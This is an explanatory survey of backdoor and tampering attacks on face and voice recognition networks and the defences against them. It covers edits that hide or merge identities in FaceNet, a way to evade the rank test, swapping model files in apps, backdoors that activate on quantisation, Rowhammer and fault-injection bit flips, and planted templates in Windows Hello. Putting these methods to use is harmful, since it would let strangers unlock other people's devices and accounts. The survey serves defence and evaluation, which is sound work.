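Zehavi and colleagues edited FaceNet, a widely used open network with 512-number embeddings, to hide ten celebrities, one at a time. The edited network failed to link two photos of the chosen person 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. When they merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, it identified photos of the two as the same person 98.47% of the time. Accuracy on everyone else mostly fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, or about three of the 6,000 photo pairs in the standard test. Hiding all ten in one network lowered accuracy by only 0.48 points.

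Merging is less reliable than these figures suggest. The projection shortens the embeddings of both people but leaves the scatter among their photos as it was, so the merged cluster is wider relative to its length. For two people whose embeddings start out perpendicular, the squared distance between normalised photos roughly doubles, and two photos of one person that used to score 0.8 would score about 0.6. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the embedding space by a factor of about √2 along the merged direction. Even so, the results for randomly chosen people depend heavily on the threshold:

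| Network trained on | Test pairs | Hiding succeeds | Merging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | Similar-looking strangers | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Similar-looking strangers | 99.53% | 67.52% |

In the lower two rows, the strangers in the test look alike, so the most accurate threshold is stricter, which makes hiding easier and merging harder. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors on a few thousand pairs, which is far too few to check a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000. A phone's threshold is probably stricter still, so merging would presumably work less often on a phone than in any row of the table.

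The attack suits a phone better than most trigger backdoors do, because the owner enrols normally and the accomplice presents their own face. The attacker needs only photos of both people and a way to get the edited network onto the owner's phone. Zehavi and colleagues suggest downloading a public network, editing it and uploading it again as a fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning often changes only the last layer. This wouldn't reach a phone whose maker trains its own network, unless somebody inside the company made the edit.

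An accuracy test will miss the edit unless it happens to include the chosen people, but a tester can detect the edit from the matrix itself. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Training is noisy enough that a last layer with 512 outputs will almost certainly have rank 512. After one projection, no input can produce output along x, so the rank falls to 511. To check for this, a tester can compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds along each of its independent directions, and look for a zero. This requires no photos and no guess about who the targets are. Rounding the weights for a small device would probably turn the zero into a small number, so the test works best before compression.

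Zehavi and colleagues also describe a way to evade their own test. The last layer of a face network normally has more inputs than outputs, over 200 more in four popular systems they checked, so many input directions have no effect on the original layer's output. The attacker can connect one of these to the empty output direction, with a strength typical of the other singular values. This restores the rank to 512, but the new connection carries none of the information that the projection deleted. They argue mathematically that the backdoor should survive, but they don't report separate success rates for this version. If it works as described, the rank test catches only attackers who skip this step. A developer would then need the original weights to compare against, or a signature that ties the file to whoever trained it.

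### Replacing the model file in an app

Apps often include their own neural networks, which an attacker can extract from the installation package. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and found usable networks in 66 of them. These apps contained 89 networks: 40 for classifying images, 31 for detecting objects, five for detecting body poses, two for changing an image's style and 11 whose purpose the researchers couldn't determine.

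They identified no face, fingerprint or voice recognition among the 89, though the unknown networks might include some and an object detector might look for faces. The 11 they attacked weren't biometric either, and recognised things like rotten fruit, banknotes, traffic signs and flowers. The closest to biometrics was a network that diagnoses diseases from images of the retina.

The survey can't show how common unprotected biometric networks are, because it searched only for TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite files and discarded any that wouldn't load. This would have excluded encrypted networks, and a bank is more likely to encrypt its face verification network than a gardening app is to encrypt its flower recognition network.

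DeepPayload (Li and colleagues, 2021) attacks neural networks in apps by adding a second, small network that detects a trigger. When it detects one, a switch replaces the main network's output with the attacker's. The attack needs no retraining, but anyone who opens the model file in a viewer can see the added parts.

Wei and colleagues keep the structure unchanged. They rebuild a trainable copy of the network from the file and collect new pictures to match its category labels. They then poison some of these pictures, retrain the copy and convert it back to the app's format. A separate network generates the trigger, a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. Averaged over the 11 networks, the results were:

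| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | – | 91.22% |
| DeepPayload | 83.88% | 87.90% |
| White square, with retraining | 95.34% | 90.83% |
| Wei and colleagues | 96.38% | 91.15% |

The new method beats DeepPayload by 12.5 points, but some of that gap probably comes from the researchers' setup. They trained DeepPayload's trigger detector themselves, and it was only 83.46% accurate, close to the attack's overall success rate. Retraining with an ordinary white square worked almost as well as retraining with the invisible pattern. The pattern's main advantage is that a person looking at the picture won't notice it. However, it has to be added digitally, so it wouldn't help someone trying to unlock a phone through its camera.

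Attacking a face network in the same way would take more work, because the attacker would first have to restore the temporary list of people used in training. Editing the last layer would be quicker and would require only photos of the people involved.

An attacker who alters a model file still has to get it onto somebody's device. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker can swap the file into the app, but they don't demonstrate this on other people's phones. An attacker might break into the developer's systems or persuade people to install a doctored copy of the app. The protections Wei and colleagues suggest include encrypting the network, hiding its weights until it runs and converting it to program code. These mainly stop people from reading the file. To stop a replacement, the app also has to check that the file is the one its developer signed.

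### Backdoors that appear after compression

Even an honest developer who guards the file carefully may change the network's behaviour by compressing it. Quantisation rounds each weight w to the nearest point on a coarse grid, so that it fits into 8 or even 4 bits:

q = round(w / S) + Z

Here S is the distance between grid points, and Z is a whole-number offset, which is zero in this example. If S = 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2. In an ordinary network, some weights round up and others round down, so the errors largely cancel. An attacker who controls the training can make the errors add up for one particular input.

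Suppose that a unit in the network fires when its total input exceeds 1.1. The trigger activates four weights of 0.26, for a total of 1.04, so the unit doesn't fire. When the developer compresses the network by rounding weights to one decimal place, the four weights become 0.3 each, the total rises to 1.2 and the unit fires. The backdoor therefore works only after compression. A clean input activates two weights of 0.26 and two of 0.24, which total 1.0 both before and after rounding, so the unit doesn't fire in either case.

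Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, define the attack by four conditions. Let f(W, x) be the output of a network with weights W on a clean input x with correct label y. Let x* be the same input with the trigger, Q(W) the quantised weights and t the attacker's label:

f(W, x) = y  
f(W, x*) = y  
f(Q(W), x) = y  
f(Q(W), x*) = t

An attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after it is quantised. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong et al., 2021) introduced attacks of this kind, using a training loss that covers both the full-precision and quantised networks. PQBackdoor, from around the same time, made them work more consistently across different ways of rounding. The attacker doesn't need to control the quantisation, because many developers use the same standard rounding methods, which the attacker can train against.

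*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats Hong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. At full precision, an ordinary backdoor in AlexNet worked 94.9% of the time, while the quantisation-activated version was dormant. Both versions of the network had an accuracy of about 83% on clean pictures at this precision. At 8 bits, both backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. Other networks showed the same pattern.

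A developer can test a network thoroughly, find no backdoor and then activate one by compressing the network for release. The obvious remedy is to test the compressed version, but according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), researchers have evaluated the overwhelming majority of backdoor defences only at full precision. A defence with good published results may therefore not work as well on the version that ships.

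Newer defences try to prevent the activation instead of detecting it. Two earlier ones, EFRAP and LAC/PDA, change how the developer rounds the weights or correct the resulting drift in the network's internal signals. Yang and colleagues leave the rounding alone and adjust the weights beforehand. Their method, QVec, first quantises the network once to see how far each weight moves:

δ = Q(W) − W

It then pushes the original weights the opposite way and quantises the result:

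W′ = W − αδ

In the example, rounding raises the weights of 0.26 by 0.04. With α = 0.5, the method first lowers them to 0.24, so they round down to 0.2. It raises the weights of 0.24 to 0.26, so they round up to 0.3. The trigger's total is now 0.8, too low to fire the unit, and the clean total is still 1.0.

If the grid stays the same, a weight rounds differently after the correction only when |δ|, the distance rounding moved it, is greater than S / (2(1 + α)). With S = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.033. Weights closer to a grid point round as before. An attacker who wants rounding to have a large effect has to put important weights near the midpoints between grid points, where the correction flips them. With α = 0.1, the cut-off would be 0.045, and the backdoor in the example would survive.

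Yang and colleagues report that QVec brought attack success close to zero on three kinds of image network, at 8 and 4 bits, while clean accuracy stayed high. To choose α, they find the values that keep clean accuracy acceptable and take the one with the lowest attack success rate. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, and would have to pick α without knowing whether it was large enough.

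QVec also doesn't help with an ordinary backdoor that is already active at full precision, or with a corrupted compression tool. Two recent attacks, QURA and LLMQuA, modify the quantisation tool's source code so that the tool adds the backdoor, which means a developer who starts with a clean network could still ship a backdoored one.

Quantisation sometimes removes a backdoor, so developers have used it as a defence. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which covers backdoors written directly into the weights of models that process both images and text, found this defence unreliable. A backdoor in the model PaliGemma still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits. In several other models, the edited weights made the quantised version useless even on clean inputs.

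None of these experiments involved biometrics. A liveness check would be the most natural target, since it is an ordinary two-label classifier. The networks on which Yang and colleagues tested their defence also included MobileNetV2, a type that Le Roux and colleagues used for liveness. It is less clear how well the attack would work on an embedding network, where the attacker has to place faces precisely enough to pass a threshold.

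### Flipping bits in memory

After the network has reached the device, an attacker can still change the copy in working memory. Flipping a single bit can change a weight greatly. A weight stored as the 8-bit integer 5 is 00000101. Flipping the second bit from the left adds 64 and makes it 69, while flipping the first, which counts as −128, makes it −123. The change can be far larger in a 32-bit floating-point number, where eight of the bits set the power of two. Flipping the highest of these turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

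Rowhammer is a way to cause such flips with software. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away and needs refreshing, typically every 64 milliseconds. If a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory, this makes charge leak faster from neighbouring rows, and some bits flip before the next refresh. The program doesn't need permission to write to those rows.

In 2025, the researchers behind OneFlip showed that one flipped bit could be enough to plant a backdoor in a full-precision network. The difficulty is flipping that bit and no others. The weak cells in a memory chip are in fixed places that vary from chip to chip, and hammering flips all the weak cells nearby. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tried OneFlip with three ordinary memory modules in a desktop PC. These are their results for VGG-16, an image network with an original accuracy of 93.3%:

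| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | OneFlip success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

Users would notice if a network's accuracy dropped to 52.5%. Roy and colleagues instead map the weak cells first, then design the backdoor around all the flips the chip will produce. Their attack succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83% for both networks they tested.

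The trigger accounts for a good part of that success. It is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a picture of 32 by 32, so it covers nearly a tenth of the picture. When the researchers kept the weights of another network, ResNet-20, out of the weak memory on the Micron module, no bits flipped, and the patch alone succeeded 62% of the time at 8 bits and 49% at full precision. With flipped bits, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 to 41 points. The sine-wave trigger on faces also fooled one clean embedding network most of the time.

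*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to a network running on a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor, an arrangement also found in many small devices. On an Intel desktop chip, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time on average across six combinations of network and precision. Average clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%.

Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, know the network's weights and have already mapped the weak cells in that machine's memory module. For the shared-memory attack, the program must also pause the victim's program twice at the right moments, once to move the weights onto weak cells and once to hammer them. Phones keep apps apart, so a downloaded app normally couldn't pause the face-unlock service, and isolated memory would be another obstacle. Knowing the weights may be becoming less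 necessary, since *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require it.

A successful attack leaves very little evidence, because the bit flips change only the copy of the network in memory and not the file in storage. If an investigator reloads the network to inspect it, the backdoor is gone. A check therefore has to cover the weights in memory. Wang and colleagues tested one that computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, just before the network runs and compares it with a known good value. It took 2.4 milliseconds for 262 kilobytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for 24 megabytes. At that rate, a one-megabyte face network would need around 10 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. Their check runs only once, when the network is loaded, so it would miss bits that flip later unless the device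 repeated it.

Neither team tested a phone, though Rowhammer does work on some. *Drammer* (2016) used it to take control of Android devices, but not to alter a neural network. Wang and colleagues leave the Arm-based Jetson, a small computer for robots and cameras, to future work.

Attacks on smaller embedded chips have mostly used physical equipment instead of software, and so far they have damaged networks without planting backdoors in them. In work published in 2021 and 2023, Dumont and colleagues caused wrong classifications by using a laser to change weights as an Arm Cortex-M3 microcontroller loaded them. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired a single electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip holding a network's weights, which corrupted roughly 6% to 8% of the bits. Floating-point networks became almost useless, while the accuracy of an 8-bit version of VGG-11 stayed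 at around 70%. The researchers ran the damaged networks on a separate graphics card, so they tested the memory but not a complete device.

On a biometric lock, random damage would most likely shut the owner out, but it could also let strangers in. Many of the corrupted floating-point weights became "not a number", for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. If that value spread to the final distance score, a program that accepts a face when the distance is below the threshold would reject everyone, but one that rejects a face when the distance is above the threshold would accept everyone. Developers can avoid this by rejecting any score that isn't a valid number.

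Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled backdoor on an embedded processor in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. They planted the backdoor beforehand, by poisoning the training data or editing the weights, and used a physical fault to trigger it rather than to flip stored weights. A pulse near an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller changes one number partway through the network's calculation, and the backdoor then makes the network output the attacker's label. The camera image is unchanged, so it contains no visible trigger pattern.

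The electromagnetic pulse produced the right fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the network and the instruction it hit. Whenever it did, the backdoor worked. At 13%, the rate for one optimised instruction, a lock that allowed five independent attempts would open about half the time. Brief disturbances to the power supply were more reliable, causing the intended fault almost every time in some tests. However, these networks classified handwritten digits and small pictures, and the test boards sent a signal marking the right moment for the fault. An attacker at a real door terminal would have to work out the timing from outside, for instance by measuring the chip's power use.

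## Testing face and voice models for hidden behaviour

A device maker that buys a face network can measure its error rates on pictures of thousands of people and still learn nothing about a backdoor. If a share p of all pictures contains the trigger, the chance that a test of n pictures includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger never appears in ordinary pictures, a test with a hundred million of them is no more likely to reveal it than a test with a hundred. Suppose the trigger is a model of glasses that one person in 100,000 wears. A test of 10,000 pictures has about a 10% chance of including the glasses. A test of a million pictures would include them about ten times, but even if the network got all ten wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

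Face-matching tests compare pairs of pictures, which makes them even less likely to expose a backdoor by chance. In the insider attack, two strangers match only if both wear the trigger. Both people would be wearing these glasses in about one random pair in ten billion. When Le Roux and colleagues tested their embedding networks on IJB-B, a public benchmark, the backdoored networks had much the same trade-off between false accepts and false rejects as the clean ones.

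### Reconstructing the trigger

In a network with a backdoor, one small change to almost any picture produces the attacker's label. A tester can search for that change. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, do so in two steps. They first look for a pattern v that makes the network f output a suspected label t when they add it to clean pictures x:

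minimise over v: average over x of [ CE(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁ ]

The first term, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives t a low probability. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. The third adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes and so penalises patterns spread over the whole picture. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two penalties. The search needs 200 clean pictures and none with the trigger.

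The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The second step therefore uses 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. For each object, the program finds the position and size at which it most resembles the smudge, pastes the object onto clean faces and counts how often the network outputs t.

Raj and colleagues tried this on 50 networks, each with a backdoor triggered by one accessory. Their collection didn't include the attacker's exact objects, but it held similar ones, such as a different model of red sunglasses. The method ranked the right type and colour of accessory among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every object in many places. After they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was two accessories worn together, the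 top-five rate fell to 20%, but the combinations that the method proposed still fooled the networks 89% of the time on average, and a maker deciding whether to reject a network doesn't need to know the trigger's exact colour.

False alarms are a bigger problem. To test a network without knowing the target, Raj and colleagues repeat the search for every label and flag the network if any object fools it more than 80% of the time. On ten poisoned and ten clean networks, they report catching 94% of the poisoned ones and flagging half of the clean ones. The 94% is presumably an average over several runs, since a single run on ten networks can't produce it. They attribute the false alarms to backdoors that arose by accident in training. Even if they are right, that doesn't help a maker tell sabotage from a carelessly assembled dataset. At these rates, if one network in 100 on the market were poisoned,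 only about one in 54 flagged networks would be poisoned.

The search also needs a target label, and an embedding network has no labels after training. A tester could instead search for a pattern that makes different people's embeddings similar, but such patterns also work on clean networks. One mask that Le Roux and colleagues optimised on other networks made a clean MobileFaceNet match 97.1% of pairs of different people. The tester would therefore have to judge whether a pattern was small enough to suggest hidden behaviour.

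Trigger reconstruction works better on a liveness check, which has only two labels, so one search from "spoof" to "live" would be enough. But the search penalises spread-out patterns, so it would probably miss a trigger like the sine wave. Edits to the last layer that target chosen people leave no trigger to reconstruct, so a tester needs the rank test or a second network to detect them.

### Comparing two networks

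Two suppliers are unlikely to plant the same backdoor, so a device could run both their networks on each picture and check that they agree. The difficulty is that every network arranges its embeddings in its own way. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, solve this with a translator, a single layer that converts an embedding e from one network into the other's arrangement:

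e′ = We + c

The matrix W and the vector c are trained on about 13,000 ordinary face photos, with no names attached, so that e′ points in the same direction as the second network's embedding of the same photo. The device then computes the cosine similarity between e′ and the second network's embedding, and raises an alarm if it is too low.

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Network A maps the owner to (1, 0) and a thief to (0, 1). Network B maps them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. The translator rotates B's embeddings back, so they match A's for both people. If B has a backdoor and the thief wears the trigger, B outputs the owner's embedding, (0, 1), which the translator converts to (1, 0). A still outputs (0, 1) for the thief, so the similarity is 0 and the device raises an alarm.

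Unnervik and colleagues tested ten combinations of networks and triggers. How many triggered pictures they missed depended on how many false alarms they tolerated:

| Clean pictures flagged | Triggered pictures missed, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% to 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% to 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% to 12.8% |

Only the last setting gives strong protection, but it also makes the device reject or question its owner more often. If the two kinds of error were independent, a device that already rejects its owner 10% of the time, the most Android allows, would reject or question the owner about 14.5% of the time. At this setting, clean pairs also flagged 13% to 31% of pictures with a trigger pattern, though there was no backdoor to activate. A plaster on the owner's cheek might also be flagged.

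The test missed some backdoors because they worked poorly. The smaller trigger was hard to train and worked only 39% of the time on average, so the researchers kept only the networks where it reached 80%. A partly effective backdoor moves the impostor's embedding only part of the way to the victim's, which leaves less disagreement to detect. The researchers expect better backdoors to be easier to catch, but have not confirmed this.

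Detection also depends on which networks are paired. At the 1% setting, a backdoored FaceNet paired with a clean FaceNet missed 0.6% to 13% of triggered pictures, while one paired with a different type of network missed 32% to 49%. Similar networks produce closer results on ordinary faces, so a disagreement is easier to spot. But they are also more likely to share a supplier or a dataset. If two suppliers trained on the same poisoned public dataset, both networks could learn the same backdoor and make the same misidentification, leaving no disagreement to detect.

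Unnervik and colleagues tested backdoors that let one particular person pass as another. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that pairing networks would also work against insider attacks, in which anyone can use the trigger, but they didn't test this. The method doesn't always need a network known to be clean, although Le Roux and colleagues describe it that way. Unnervik and colleagues also detected triggers with two backdoored networks, provided the backdoors differed.

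Pairing the embedding networks does not protect against a poisoned liveness check. If a thief holds up a photo of the owner with the trigger on it, the liveness check will accept the photo as a live face, and both embedding networks will correctly match it to the owner. The maker would need a second liveness check too.

### Screening faces and voices as they arrive

A device or developer can also inspect each sample for signs of a trigger and leave the network alone. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes TrueBiometric, a system that shows every picture to five commercial AI models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A prompt tells the models to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted glasses and similar oddities. If at least three models report one, the system treats the picture as poisoned.

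On two face datasets, the vote caught all 27 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged six of 173 clean ones. With so few poisoned pictures, the true miss rate could be around 10%. The vote was clearly better than some of its members, one of which flagged nearly half the clean faces in one dataset. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the prompt lists the kinds of trigger that the researchers used, including make-up, and most of its examples are things that look out of place, whereas a real pair of glasses on a real face does not.

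TrueBiometric then tries to repair the flagged pictures. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction makes a separate classifier f more confident of the correct label y:

x ← x − α · sign(gradient of the loss L(f(x), y))

The step size α is small, and the program limits the total change. Wahida and colleagues report that this procedure recovered the correct label for every poisoned picture. This was almost inevitable, because the procedure alters each picture until the classifier outputs the target label. It also assumes a classifier trained only on clean data, and someone who has one has little use for the poisoned network.

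The repair would be dangerous on a locked phone. The person in front of the camera has not been identified, and the only label the phone could supply is "owner". The program would then edit the picture of a thief's face until the classifier accepted it as the owner's. The repair makes more sense for training pictures, which already have labels, but only if the attacker has left those labels correct.

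*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a recording for triggers that are too robust or too fragile by altering it and checking how a speaker recognition network's answer responds. Mixing in another person's speech should often change the answer, but a loud tone that acts as a trigger keeps forcing the same one. A little noise or echo shouldn't change the answer, but it can destroy a trigger that depends on the exact acoustics of a room, and the network then identifies the real speaker again.

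STEP applies 11 mild distortions and notes whether each one changes the answer. It also mixes the recording with others at three strengths, five times each, and notes how often the answer changes. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score the two sets of results. STEP combines the scores as

s = (1 − β) · s(mild) + β · s(mixed)

and gives more weight to whichever score varies less on clean recordings. For example, if the variances are 0.04 for the mild distortions and 0.01 for the mixing, β = (1/0.01) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 0.8.

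The average equal error rate over seven attacks was 4.54%, with a worst case of 8.47%. STRIP, an older method that relies on mixing alone, averaged 13.54%. Another method, SCALE-UP, changes the strength of the input and checks whether the model's output stays the same. It did no better than guessing in the main test because audio systems often normalise the volume first. Developers evidently can't assume that a defence designed for images will work on audio.

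Those results are for identifying a speaker from a list of 251. In the one test on speaker verification, the equal error rate was 1.2%, but the only trigger was a fixed tone, which is among the easiest to detect. Wang and colleagues also played triggers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones, and STEP detected every trigger that worked. They leave open whether an attacker who knows about STEP could design a trigger that is neither too robust nor too fragile. The all-pass filter trigger seems fragile, but it wasn't among the seven attacks.

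*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) targets only one kind of trigger, which raises the pitch of the voice to hide a short high-frequency beep. Its program measures the pitch, the energy above 4,000 hertz and how much both vary, then combines them into a score for each recording. A second network examines the recordings that this score doesn't filter out. Together, the two steps cut the attack success rate from at least 95% to between 4% and 15%, depending on the dataset.

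This defence screens whole accounts, with ten recordings each, rather than single unlock attempts. It also looks for accounts in which an attacker has replaced half of the recordings. It found 93% to 95% of these, but on the two separate datasets a quarter to a third of the accounts it flagged for this were clean or had a different problem. The pitch test would not detect a trigger that does not change pitch or high frequencies.

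### Stopping a backdoor during training

A developer who trains the network can also intervene during training. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that networks trained from scratch usually learn a trigger, such as a coloured square, before they learn faces, because the trigger is simpler. The network therefore reaches high accuracy suspiciously early on the identity with the poisoned pictures.

The defence, Early Identity Pruning, counts how often the network recognises each person in the training set. After every 500 batches it deletes the best-recognised person from the data and restarts the count, until it has removed ten people. In all five types of embedding network tested, this removed the poisoned identity early, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. Removing the nine unpoisoned people from a dataset of thousands made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Implementations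 should follow the written description rather than the printed pseudocode, which selects the person with the lowest accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues don't show that pruning still finds a trigger in a network that already recognises faces, like those used for the main attack results. The trigger has less of a head start in such a network. Many developers start from a downloaded network, and they can't rely on pruning to find a trigger there.

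They also recommend large datasets with many people and a cap on the number of pictures of each person, because the attack's success rate fell sharply when less than 0.05% of the pictures were poisoned. In a dataset of a million pictures, a cap of 100 per person would limit an attack on a single identity to a poison rate of 0.01%, at which it almost never worked.

An attacker might get around both measures by spreading poisoned pictures across many identities. No single person would then have many of them, so a cap would have no effect and pruning might have no obvious target. Le Roux and colleagues used many identities when they shuffled labels in their master-face experiment, and an insider could still have used the result. However, they used a higher poison rate for that experiment and didn't test it against either defence.

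### What could run on a phone

None of these researchers ran their defence on a phone. Their reported settings do give some idea of the cost:

| Method | Who would use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Maker, before release | 200 passes over 200 pictures for every label |
| Model pairing | Device, at each unlock | A second network and a translator |
| TrueBiometric | Developer, on training data | Five online queries per picture, plus repairs |
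| STEP | Device, for each recording | 26 extra runs of the network |
| Pitch and beep screening | Service, at enrolment | 4 to 6 seconds per user on a workstation |
| Early Identity Pruning | Developer, during training | A running count of correct answers |

Model pairing looks like the most practical method for face unlock. Le Roux and colleagues doubt that deployed systems have the computing power for it, but one of the two networks Unnervik and colleagues used was apparently a MobileFaceNet, which is small enough for phones. A translator between two 512-number embeddings has 262,656 weights, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte at 8 bits each. It trains in seconds on a consumer graphics card, so the maker could prepare it in advance.

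STEP's 26 runs can go through the network as one batch, which a smart speaker on mains power could probably manage. TrueBiometric is a poor fit because it sends the user's face to outside companies, which local processing is meant to avoid.

Nearly all of a device's alarms will be false, whichever detector it runs. If one recording in 100,000 contained a trigger and STEP ran at its average equal error rate, about one alarm in 4,800 would be real. The device should respond to an alarm by asking for the passcode, which delays an honest user by a few seconds and stops the attacker.

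### What certification examines

Independent laboratories already test biometric products, but mostly for attacks other than data poisoning. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, certifies biometric components on their false accept rate, false reject rate and how often fakes get through. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 30107 sets out how to measure and report a system's ability to detect presentation attacks. The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks, in which someone feeds a prepared image or video into the software in place of the camera's signal.

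*QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) describes rules from ETSI, a European standards body, that cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher performance together. The end-2026 deadline applies to qualified trust service providers, which are companies that supply services such as legally recognised electronic signatures, and not to phone makers.

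A backdoored network could pass all of these tests unless the laboratory happened to use the trigger. Tests for presentation attacks might catch a trigger that looks like a mask or a printed pattern. But earlier research cited by Unnervik and colleagues used moustaches and facial expressions as triggers, and a liveness check isn't designed to reject either. A face-quality check doesn't help much. In a preliminary test by Le Roux and colleagues, one passed between 70% and 90% of triggered faces.

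Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum attack success rate.

The duty probably won't apply to most of the devices discussed here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares passers-by with a watch list. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks.

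The 2024 text of the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a maker of watch-list cameras needs to take the date from the amended text.

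## False templates written at enrolment or into storage

If a phone's face template describes a thief's face, the phone can unlock for the thief even if its face network passes every test for hidden behaviour. The network represents the thief's face accurately, so the match score exceeds the threshold. A second network wouldn't detect the attack, because it would process the face correctly too. The attacker needs only a way to influence the template, not a trigger, training data or access to the network's weights.

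An attacker can plant a false template either by writing it into the device's storage or by corrupting the samples that the device captures while somebody enrols.

### Planted templates in Windows Hello for Business

Windows Hello for Business is Microsoft's system for signing in to company networks without a password. ERNW, a German security company, analysed it for the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, and described the results in a series of blog posts, *Windows Hello for Business* (2025).

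The weakness exists because a face can't be used in cryptographic calculations the way a password can. When someone signs in with a password, the computer uses a hash of it in those calculations, so a wrong password gives a wrong result. A face only unlocks a key that the laptop already holds. If the face matches the template, the laptop uses the key to sign a request to the company's server. The server can check the signature but not whose face the laptop scanned.

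Windows encrypts the templates, but the biometric service has to decrypt them before the user has provided any secret. Everything needed for decryption must therefore already be on the machine, where a local administrator can access it. The database also contains a hash of its contents to reveal changes, but an administrator can recalculate the hash after making a change.

In ERNW's first demonstration, an administrator and another employee had both enrolled on one computer. The researchers swapped the account identifiers attached to the two templates, and each person's face then opened the other's account. In August 2025, a later instalment of ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* series described a more flexible version, in which an attacker enrols on any Windows machine, extracts the template and places it under the victim's account on the target machine. According to TechSpot's *New Faceplant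 attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello*, the researchers demonstrated this on stage with a template created on a separate laptop.

Microsoft says that the enrolment data are specific to the device and never leave it. Windows normally handles the data this way, but ERNW's demonstration shows that nothing in the template prevented it from working on another machine.

The attacker needs administrator rights on a computer that the victim uses. Someone with those rights can already install spyware or read local files, but they shouldn't be able to act as another employee on the company network. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most PCs, can stop them from copying the victim's key, but a false template lets them use the key without copying it. According to *Windows Hello for Business* (David and Oßwald, 2025), the worst case is when the victim is an administrator of the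 whole network.

ERNW reported the problem to Microsoft but didn't expect a fix, because similar problems had gone unresolved and Microsoft already offered Enhanced Sign-in Security. This optional mode isolates the biometric process. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reported that the mode blocks the attack but not all PCs support it. David and Oßwald gave new ThinkPads with AMD processors as an example of PCs that don't.

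### What has changed since August 2025

The basic design seems unchanged, though Microsoft has extended the protection around it. *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security* (Huculak, 2026) covers an update that brought the isolated mode to external fingerprint readers. *Microsoft Locks Down Login Prompts After Windows Hello Injection Flaw* (Windows Report) describes a separate February 2026 fix concerning malicious tools that simulate keyboard input at sign-in prompts, but that fix didn't address stored templates.

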